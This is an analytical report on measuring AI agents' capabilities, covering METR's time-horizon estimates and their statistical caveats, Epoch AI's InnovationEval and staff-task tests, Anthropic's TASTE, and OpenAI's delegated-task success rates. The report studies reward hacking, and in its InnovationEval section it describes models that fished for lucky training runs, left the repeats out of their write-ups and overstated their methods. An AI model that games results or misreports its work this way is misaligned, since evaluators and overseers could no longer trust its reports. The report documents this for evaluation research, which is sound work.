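METR found a similar problem when it left out the publicly available tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster. If so, its high scores are genuine but may not carry over to other long tasks.

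METR's estimates become less reliable when a model solves most of the test tasks, because locating a horizon requires both tasks that the model passes and longer ones that it fails. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, and the suite has nothing longer than 30 hours. That left only a few failures on long tasks to show where the model's success rate drops.

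The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Some of the random samples of tasks used to calculate it leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, so the fitted curve falls slowly and doesn't reach 50% success until far beyond 30 hours. Other samples include those failures several times, and the curve falls to 50% after five or six hours. The lower limit is more certain because METR has many more short tasks than long ones.

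In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher agreed that the suite can't accurately measure the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Longer tasks would help, but Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a good programmer available for a month. METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer tasks together, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

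The intervals also leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Witkin expects this uncertainty to be enormous because METR had so few baseliners per task. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals by only 14%, since random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Errors from comparing with the wrong people wouldn't cancel out this way.

### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the curve

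METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, when its fitting software still applied a penalty proportional to the square of the curve's slope. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid extreme fits, but METR later found little justification for this one. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks it attempted, and most of those were much shorter than its horizon. The penalty flattened the curve fitted to these results, so the curve fell to 50% at too long a task length. For weak models, the penalty made the estimated horizon too short.

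The correction on 3 March 2026 lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours. METR then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted how each model would do on it. The best predictions came from METR's usual curve with the same slope for every model, which gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours.

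| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with the penalty | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

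All of these figures lie within the published interval, but every alternative is lower than the corrected estimate. "Between five and twelve hours" would be a fairer summary of METR's evidence on Opus 4.6 than "twelve hours".

### Training aimed at similar tasks

AI developers train their models heavily on the kinds of work that METR tests. According to METR's published descriptions of its HCAST tasks, most of those between one and a half and three and a half hours long involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on more problems like these. A developer might do this without thinking about METR, because these skills are valuable anyway.

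METR largely accepts that training on automatically scored tasks may make its estimates too high. Kwa points out that developers can train agents on any such task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do, which is difficult. Rein told AXRP that the concern is legitimate, but he thinks the same training methods may work in other fields once developers apply them there. Nobody knows how much this training raises the horizons.

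METR's estimates could be too high if models have memorised answers to some tasks. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study and found that 21 contained problems that were already public, 11 of them with public solutions. In the current suite, METR counts about 15% of individual tasks as public. If models were mostly recalling answers, their time horizons should fall when METR uses only private tasks, but for most models they barely change. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect from training on similar problems, because that would help with private tasks too.

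### Reward hacking

A reward hack that METR's reviewers miss counts as a pass and makes the estimated horizon too long. METR describes how it looks for hacks but gives no figure for how much they change its results.

The checks can also make a horizon too short, because when METR marks a hacked run as a failure, it doesn't know whether the agent could have done the task honestly. If a model cheats often, its estimate can depend as much on how METR treats those runs as on what the model can do. This may be why METR couldn't get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

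### Reasons the figures may be too low

Many programmers suspect that METR's scaffolds limit the models' performance. Companies have put a lot of work into products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, and Triframe picks each action from several proposals.

METR (2026) compared the scaffolds and found no significant difference. When it resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Claude Code and Codex are built for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR acknowledges that its setup was rough and that a model trained specifically for Codex might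 do better, but it doubts that the horizon would double.

Token limits didn't seem to affect the estimates much either. METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. These results are for models from 2025, and newer agents may make better use of long runs.

Broken tasks can lower the estimated horizon because an agent may fail through no fault of its own. In the Codex trial, for example, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore them. Repairs to faulty tasks may also explain part of the rise in GPT-5's horizon in METR's January 2026 update. But very short broken tasks can raise a strong model's 50% horizon, because failures on them flatten the fitted curve.

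Kwa mentions another possible bias. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but if it tends to pick tasks because models fail them, the suite will be harder for AI than a typical set of tasks of the same length.

METR's estimates may also be too low for the best agents because its suite has few very long tasks. Cotra thinks that agents already have horizons of more than 100 hours on some software projects with extremely precise instructions, such as writing a C compiler. METR's suite has no such projects, so it can't be used to test her claim.

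METR's baseliners fail many of the tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model's success rate with theirs and looks for the task length at which people start to do better. By this measure, Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the baseliners. But if properly motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon by the same method drops to 35.9 minutes. METR's data on human failures are too weak for a measure this sensitive.

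### Human time is not a scale of ability

Some critics accept METR's time horizons as lengths but object to treating them as a measure of ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that human time isn't an interval scale of ability, meaning that equal increases in time may not be equal increases in ability. Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale of temperature, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30.

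If each added minute of time horizon represented the same amount of progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, an increase of 426 minutes. Few people would say Opus 4.6 was that large an advance.

Lewis argues that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Someone may recall a times table in a second but need weeks to learn enough to answer a doctoral exam question. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons. METR's data fit this pattern, since a model's horizon doubles for roughly every six percentage points it gains on the whole suite. OpenAI's o3 scored 66% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times as long.

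The difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a curve that could take any smooth shape to this relationship, using 26 AI models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for these models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

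The argument is strong, but time horizons are still useful for their main purpose. A manager deciding what to hand to an agent cares how long the work would take a person, and 12 hours of work is twice as much as six. Lewis allows that time might be a reasonable measure of economic usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour. The argument also leaves the ranking of models mostly unchanged. But an agent with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and Kwa agrees that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work can be automated.

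### Which objections affect the trend

METR's researchers are most confident that time horizons on their tasks have grown roughly exponentially. They are less sure of the exact doubling time, less sure still of any model's horizon, and least sure how far these findings apply to real software work. They argue that even a tenfold error in the estimated horizons would only delay their forecasts. With a doubling time of seven months, horizons grow tenfold in a little under two years.

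Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same for short and long tasks. An expert can't do a one-minute task much faster than a baseliner, but might finish a ten-hour task in one hour. In that extreme case, measured growth from one minute to ten hours would really be growth from one minute to one hour. There would be about six doublings instead of nine, so a seven-month doubling time would become about 11 months.

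ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the real effect is smaller. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons a lot. If stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and METR would have underestimated the growth. This remains untested because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

*How to game the METR plot* raised the opposite worry, that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees exponential growth. A METR researcher tried a crude straight-line fit, and a commenter estimated success rates separately at each task length. Both still found exponential growth, and the critic later accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The trend appears because METR's tasks span a huge range of lengths and models' overall scores have risen steadily.

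The apparent speed-up since 2024 is less certain. METR guessed the times for most of the longest tasks, so if its guesses were too high, it may have overstated how fast growth became in 2025. Lewis also suspects that steady improvement may have looked like acceleration once models began to pass HCAST tasks, because METR's shortest tasks need only one action, while an HCAST task needs many in a row. If an agent's success rate on each action rises from 95% to 98%, its score on one-step tasks hardly changes, but its chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises from 36% to 67%. Epoch AI's index also sped up in 2024, but Lewis thinks new reasoning benchmarks may have distorted it in a similar way.

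These arguments cast more doubt on a speed-up in ability than on a speed-up in task length. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, the 50% horizon in METR's current suite rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling in under four months on average. The whole increase was above the range of two to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. The intervals for both models are wide, but the length of tasks that agents can finish probably did grow faster in 2025 than the original trend of doubling every seven months.

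METR's data can't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. The 2026 reanalysis fitted several growth curves to models released since 2023, and the curves matched the data about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches one month of work in September 2028 if the doubling time stays constant, or in November 2027 if growth steadily accelerates.

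## Longer and more open-ended tests of late 2026

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had run its next test of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, before the model's release. The test used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and didn't produce a time horizon. METR wanted a quick upper bound, meaning a level of difficulty that the model clearly couldn't reach. Finding this bound takes less work than fitting a curve, because testers can skip every task they expect the model to pass. If the model fails nearly all of the hardest tasks, its limit is below that level of difficulty.

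METR concluded that it couldn't find Mythos 5's limit by testing alone without building more hard tasks, because the model passed too many of the existing ones. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR had put at 16 hours or more, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved.

Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. These weaknesses have little to do with task length. An agent can misread an instruction as easily in a ten-minute task as in a ten-day one, although it wastes more work in the longer task before anyone notices.

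METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the 38 tasks, its knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, which suggested that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. Mythos 5 could still finish some multi-week projects alone, or many with a little help, without contradicting that judgment. METR added that a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information from the developer.

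### The November update and the working week

METR published results from TH2, a new suite of longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. METR estimates that some of these tasks would take people far longer than those in Time Horizon 1.1, the longest of which took 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues tested only models that developers had released publicly.

The public learned of the work-week figure mainly through the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

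If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, the model would fail half of 40-hour tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon. The same ratio would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year. This is close to METR's earlier finding with Time Horizon 1.1, where horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. So the longer tasks have revealed neither a slowdown nor a further speed-up.

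At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to a month of work (167 hours) in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. In METR's original study, the central estimate for that milestone was mid-2029. Even if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were four hours, the milestone would come only a year later at the same growth rate.

But the recent growth rate is hard to check because it depends on which curve is used to estimate the horizon of one older model, Opus 4.6. METR estimated a horizon of just under 12 hours for that model, which came out in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra was available about eight months later. Going from 12 hours to Astra's 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months, which would be slower than the reported trend. But METR's best-predicting curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about 8 hours 20 minutes. Starting from there, horizons would have doubled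 every three and a half months, almost exactly in line with the trend.

### Mostly estimated human times

Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

Estimates of task times can distort the growth rate if they are less accurate for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose METR's times for the older tasks are correct but its estimates for the new, longer ones are double the true times. GPT-6 Astra's horizon would then be about 20 hours. The growth since Opus 4.6 would shrink from 1.7 doublings to 0.7, and the doubling time over those eight months would rise from four and a half months to about 11.

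ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to errors shared by all the human times, but that finding doesn't cover errors in only the longest times. Those times could instead be too low, because people often underestimate how long a large project will take. If METR's estimators did so, the best models' horizons would be longer than a working week.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argued the day after METR's update that extrapolations from its chart greatly overstate what agents do in real jobs. He used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam put the length of real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

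Some of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than its baseliners at fixing issues in code the staff maintain. If the companies measure task length by the time their experienced employees would need, correcting for that would shrink the gap to between twofold and eightfold. The rest could easily reflect how much messier real work is. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite.

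### Designing evaluations and scoring philosophy

METR also tested models on research work that a program can't score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

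These tests matter because models could keep improving quickly on METR's software tasks while improving much more slowly at the decisions surrounding those tasks. Developers have made models better at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This works well when a program can score each attempt immediately, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

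Designing an evaluation requires many such decisions. Suppose METR asked for a test of whether agents can find errors in experimental data. A model could quickly write instructions, a data file with some errors in it and a scoring program. But the test would be useless if an agent could spot the errors by their formatting, or if the scoring program marked an agent wrong for flagging a reading that any good analyst would question. Even experienced people miss such problems, as METR's repairs to its own suite in January 2026 show.

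Press reports of the results seem to contradict each other. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if METR's standard is lower than what its researchers need to use a design. A borderline design might contain a sound idea but need so much repair that a researcher would rather start again. "Borderline" also suggests that the graders weren't sure. The success rate is still zero for someone who wants to hand over the whole job, and Faisal similarly reads the results as promising but not yet usable.

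The ratings show progress that pass-or-fail scoring would hide. Under pass or fail, a model that moves from hopeless designs to nearly usable ones scores zero both times, and a small improvement could then raise its score sharply. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" took about a year. It's hard to say when models will produce designs that METR uses, because METR has few tests of this kind and each result is a judgement on a rough scale. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks that rely heavily on judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

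Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a similar test with a wider range of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to people.

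Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying an average of 65% of the rubric, a list of things that good work should include. This score isn't a success rate, because a model could get 65% on every task without producing anything that Epoch would accept from an employee.

In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. Still, the models had improved since an earlier trial, in which AI failed every task that Epoch's Anson Ho took from his own job.

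GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's everyday work at around the time it reportedly reached a time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks. The two results are compatible. Planning a research project may take an Epoch employee much less than a week, but a good plan depends on what Epoch already knows, what its readers care about and which questions are worth the money. METR's software tasks either include most of that information in their instructions or don't require it.

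### InnovationEval: rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether agents could carry out a whole machine learning research project, from first idea to final write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of this test, called InnovationEval. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text, and compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published.

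The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye chose two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that had not seen the SDPO paper, and cut off their internet access so they couldn't find it. Each model had to beat a strong existing method and could use 3,000 GPU-hours, which is about 16 days on a machine with eight of the graphics processors used to train AI.

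Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain didn't come from the method. After Owen and Bye corrected for both problems, its share of SDPO's improvement fell to 15%. If the existing method had scored 50 points and SDPO 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have scored 51.5. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the existing one.

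Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves some randomness, so this makes even a useless change look good. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about one and a half points above the true value. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training.)

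Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer and more important than they were. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, an evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have counted two successes, so a person had to check each result carefully. That checking uses up much of the time an autonomous researcher is meant to save.

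Newer models came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study. These models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task easier because they no longer had to come up with the idea, but they still didn't match the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, although it never mentioned the technique in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

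Besides lacking good ideas, the models had trouble judging when to keep working on one. A good method often looks bad at first because of a programming error or a badly chosen setting, and a researcher has to decide whether to fix it or drop it. Fable 5.1 dropped a method that had worked for its inventors.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, although they say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The study is small and uses only one published technique. The researchers who published that technique had succeeded, but many human attempts to invent a better training method fail. Experienced researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents can't reliably produce a publishable advance on demand, but weaker evidence that they are worse than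 a typical researcher.

### TASTE: judging research proposals

Anthropic's benchmark TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests only one part of research, judging which projects are worth doing, without anyone carrying them out. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model being tested has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be little better than guessing.

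TASTE also shows how hard it is to build such a test. Experts' first preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after Anthropic let the raters discuss their scores and kept only the judgements the raters felt confident about. Since experts also disagree with one another on questions like these, a model that disagrees with them does not necessarily have poor judgement.

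### Fast feedback and other explanations

The results of these tests vary a lot, even among models released within a few months of each other:

| Test | What the model had to do | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's longer tasks | Finish long, mostly software tasks | Pass mark | About a working week for GPT-6 Astra, according to press reports |
| METR's evaluation design | Design a new AI evaluation | METR staff's scores | "Borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5; no design considered useful |
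| Epoch's staff tasks | Do regular Epoch work | Rubric and employee standard | 65% of the rubric for the best models in October; no model met the employee standard in November |
| InnovationEval | Invent and test a training method | Gain from a published method | 15% of the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| TASTE | Choose between research proposals | Experts' preferences | 60% agreement for Fable 5, 77% for people |

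Feedback probably explains much of the pattern. An agent that is repairing a program can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, so it can recover from dozens of bad guesses. But an agent that is designing an evaluation can't easily find out whether METR's researchers will want to use it. It has to predict what they will think, and it may not find out it was wrong until the work is over.

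Fast feedback helps during training too. Developers can let a model practise on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they can't ask METR's staff to mark millions of evaluation designs. Agents therefore have less practice at such work and fewer chances to correct themselves while they do it. The tests can't separate these two effects. If lack of practice is the main problem, developers might overcome it by finding better ways to score open-ended work, but if agents need constant correction, they would still struggle wherever results arrive slowly.

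InnovationEval complicates this explanation, because its agents did have a clear numerical score, but the score was unreliable and took a lot of computation to measure. As an invented example, suppose a new method raises the score by one point, chance alone typically moves a run's score by one point, and each run takes 50 GPU-hours. A researcher would need about 16 runs of each method, old and new, to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Testing that one idea would use 1,600 GPU-hours, more than half the budget. This problem is common in machine learning research. An agent used to immediate and dependable scores may abandon a good idea too early or, as both models did, mistake luck for progress or present it as progress.

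The tests also leave different amounts of the work to the agent. InnovationEval's agents had to find an idea, program it, manage the budget, interpret the results and report them honestly, and a serious mistake at any stage could spoil the project. In most software tasks, someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a solution. The same model could therefore do well on long software tasks and poorly on InnovationEval without either result being wrong.

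The models aren't the same either. InnovationEval's main result is for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because Owen and Bye needed models that hadn't been trained on the SDPO paper. Any test based on rediscovering published work has this problem, since the newest models have usually been trained on the most recent papers. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly reached a working week on METR's tasks, came out later, so some of the difference could be due to newer models being better. But GPT-6 Astra also fell short of SDPO, even though it had probably been trained on the paper.

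A more direct test would give the same agents the same research problem several times, with immediate results in some runs and results only after long, noisy experiments in others. If the agents succeeded much less often in the slower runs, a long time horizon on software tasks would be a poor predictor of how well agents do research of the same length.

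## OpenAI's records of research tasks given to agents

OpenAI can measure how often agents finish research work outside tests, because its researchers use coding agents throughout the day and the company analyses their sessions. Its figures cover delegated tasks, meaning real work that someone chose to give to an agent. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without human intervention. Two days later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new test results, in which the best public models could reportedly finish tasks of about a working week.

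### How a session becomes a success rate

In an invented session, a researcher asks an agent to add a new test to a training run. The agent writes the code and starts it. The researcher points out that the code is reading an old version of the data. The agent switches to the right version, and the test works.

OpenAI described in September 2026 how it analyses such sessions. An AI system that OpenAI calls an agentic classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and it would probably count this session as a success. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. If the estimate here is three hours, the task goes into the two-to-four-hour group. The researcher's remark about the data counts as an intervention, so the success would not be counted as unassisted.

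OpenAI calculates the success rate by leaving out every task whose outcome remains uncertain and dividing the number of successes by the number of remaining tasks. Its September graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users, so a few heavy users can't dominate a result.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the unassisted success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 32 as unassisted successes, 38 as failed or needing help, and 30 as uncertain. Without the uncertain tasks, the rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%. Counting all 100 tasks, the rate would be 32% if the agents had failed all 30 uncertain ones and 62% if they had completed them all without help.

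It's unclear whether this raises or lowers OpenAI's figures. Outcomes are easiest to establish for work that a program can check, such as code that either runs or crashes, and agents are best at that kind of work. But a researcher who gets what they wanted may close the session without saying so, leaving little evidence that the agent succeeded.

OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Much of what it counts as research is therefore ordinary software engineering.

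### Successes that needed help

Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of OpenAI's task-length groups, but these rates included tasks on which a person had helped. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also said that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

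Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks of four to eight hours to agents, and 60 succeed. If a person intervened in more than half of those 60, agents completed fewer than 30 alone, so the unassisted success rate is below 30%, compared with 60% overall.

OpenAI's November figures show that agents completed 25% of complex inference coding tasks without help. Agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a correction or a hint. The summary on Udinmwen's article about these figures says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", which may therefore overstate the failure rate.

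An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed one. In the session above, the agent might have noticed the old data by itself once the results looked odd. In the example with 100 tasks, agents succeeded on 60, fewer than 30 of them without help. The number they could have completed alone is between the number of unassisted successes and 60. OpenAI could narrow this range by rerunning tasks on which a researcher had intervened, this time with nobody present.

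The opposite error is also possible, because a researcher can help an agent without intervening. A researcher who expects trouble with an eight-hour job may split it into four two-hour jobs and check each result before delegating the next. If the classifier treats these as separate tasks, it could count four unassisted successes, even though the agent never had to plan the whole job or notice that an early step had gone wrong.

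### The November figures

OpenAI's November report gave unassisted success rates directly, so readers no longer had to work them out from the share of successes with help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for two length groups:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

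Chance is unlikely to explain these increases. If the true rate hadn't changed, gaps of 22 or 23 percentage points would be rare even if each figure came from only 50 independent sessions, the minimum OpenAI allowed in its September graph.

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so combining these figures with those from September is risky. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October, so the total success rate would have been 70% if half of the successes still involved help. But the share that needed help may well have fallen since the summer, and the new method may count successes or interventions differently.

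Success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed would predict. At that rate, 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI found 35%. As in METR's suite, some tasks are probably easy for agents at either length, and others are too hard even when they are short.

### Large differences between kinds of work

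The kind of work affects agents' success rate more than doubling a task's length does. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments, where models practise or take tests, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users.

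Length could explain part of this gap if monitoring jobs are typically shorter. The work is also very different. An agent that monitors a run has to read measurements and logs and recognise when something looks wrong. Serving code has to give correct answers quickly on many machines at once and fit into a large existing system, so one bad assumption can make an otherwise good program unusable.

The 79% may also overstate how well the agents did, depending on how the classifier scores monitoring jobs. Suppose ten of 100 training runs have a real fault. An agent that always reports that everything is fine would be right about 90 runs but miss all ten faults. To judge a monitor, one needs to know how many faults it caught and how many false alarms it raised.

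The length of a monitoring job is also ambiguous. A person may be responsible for a training run for eight hours but look at it for only five minutes each hour. That job is 40 minutes long, or eight hours if the estimate includes waiting. Including waiting would put easy tasks into the groups of long tasks and raise those groups' success rates.

### A time horizon from two length groups

These figures can give a rough 50% time horizon, using the same curve that METR fits to its own results. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour group is about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the middle of the next group is twice as long, at 5 hours 40 minutes. In October the log odds of success were ln(46/54), or −0.16, in the first group and ln(35/65), or −0.62, in the second, a fall of 0.46 per doubling of task length.

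The log odds are zero at the 50% horizon. Raising them from −0.16 to zero requires shortening tasks by 0.16 divided by 0.46, or about 0.35 doublings. This puts the October horizon at 2 hours 13 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes.

Each month has only two groups, so the slopes are very uncertain. The October slope is much shallower than the March slope, which could be a real change or estimation error. The table therefore also shows the horizons calculated using the average of the two slopes for both months.

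| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 50%, same slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min |
| 80%, same slope | 7 min | 28 min |

The 50% horizon for October is a little over two hours either way. It would be somewhat shorter if most tasks in each group were near the group's lower end, which is likely if researchers delegate more short tasks than long ones. The growth rate is less certain. The horizon doubled about every five months with separate slopes and every three and a half months with the same slope. The second figure is close to the 3.6 months that press reports give for METR's tests.

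The 80% horizons are much weaker evidence, because neither group's success rate was near 80%. Depending on the slope, the 80% horizon either hardly grew or quadrupled in seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between METR's chart and real work is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the chart had predicted. The two length groups above can't confirm that. Results on tasks short enough for agents to complete about 80% of them would be a much better test.

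Naam's estimate of the gap also depends on which model's METR horizon one uses. At 80% success, the gap is 33-fold when Naam matches the METR-based estimate to the models in OpenAI's data, and 133-fold for the strongest model available on 1 September, whose estimated horizon was 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, near the lower October estimate in the table. Both METR-based horizons are predictions from models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

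### Why this isn't METR's time horizon

A 40-hour working week is 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes. The two numbers measure different things, so this ratio does not show that METR exaggerates what agents can do by a factor of 18.

Interventions alone could explain much of the difference. In METR's tests, an agent can make a mistake, notice it an hour later and still pass. At OpenAI, a researcher who sees the mistake will usually point it out at once, and the task then can't count as an unassisted success. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, counting the assisted ones too would raise that group's success rate to 70%. The 50% horizon would then be longer than 5 hours 40 minutes.

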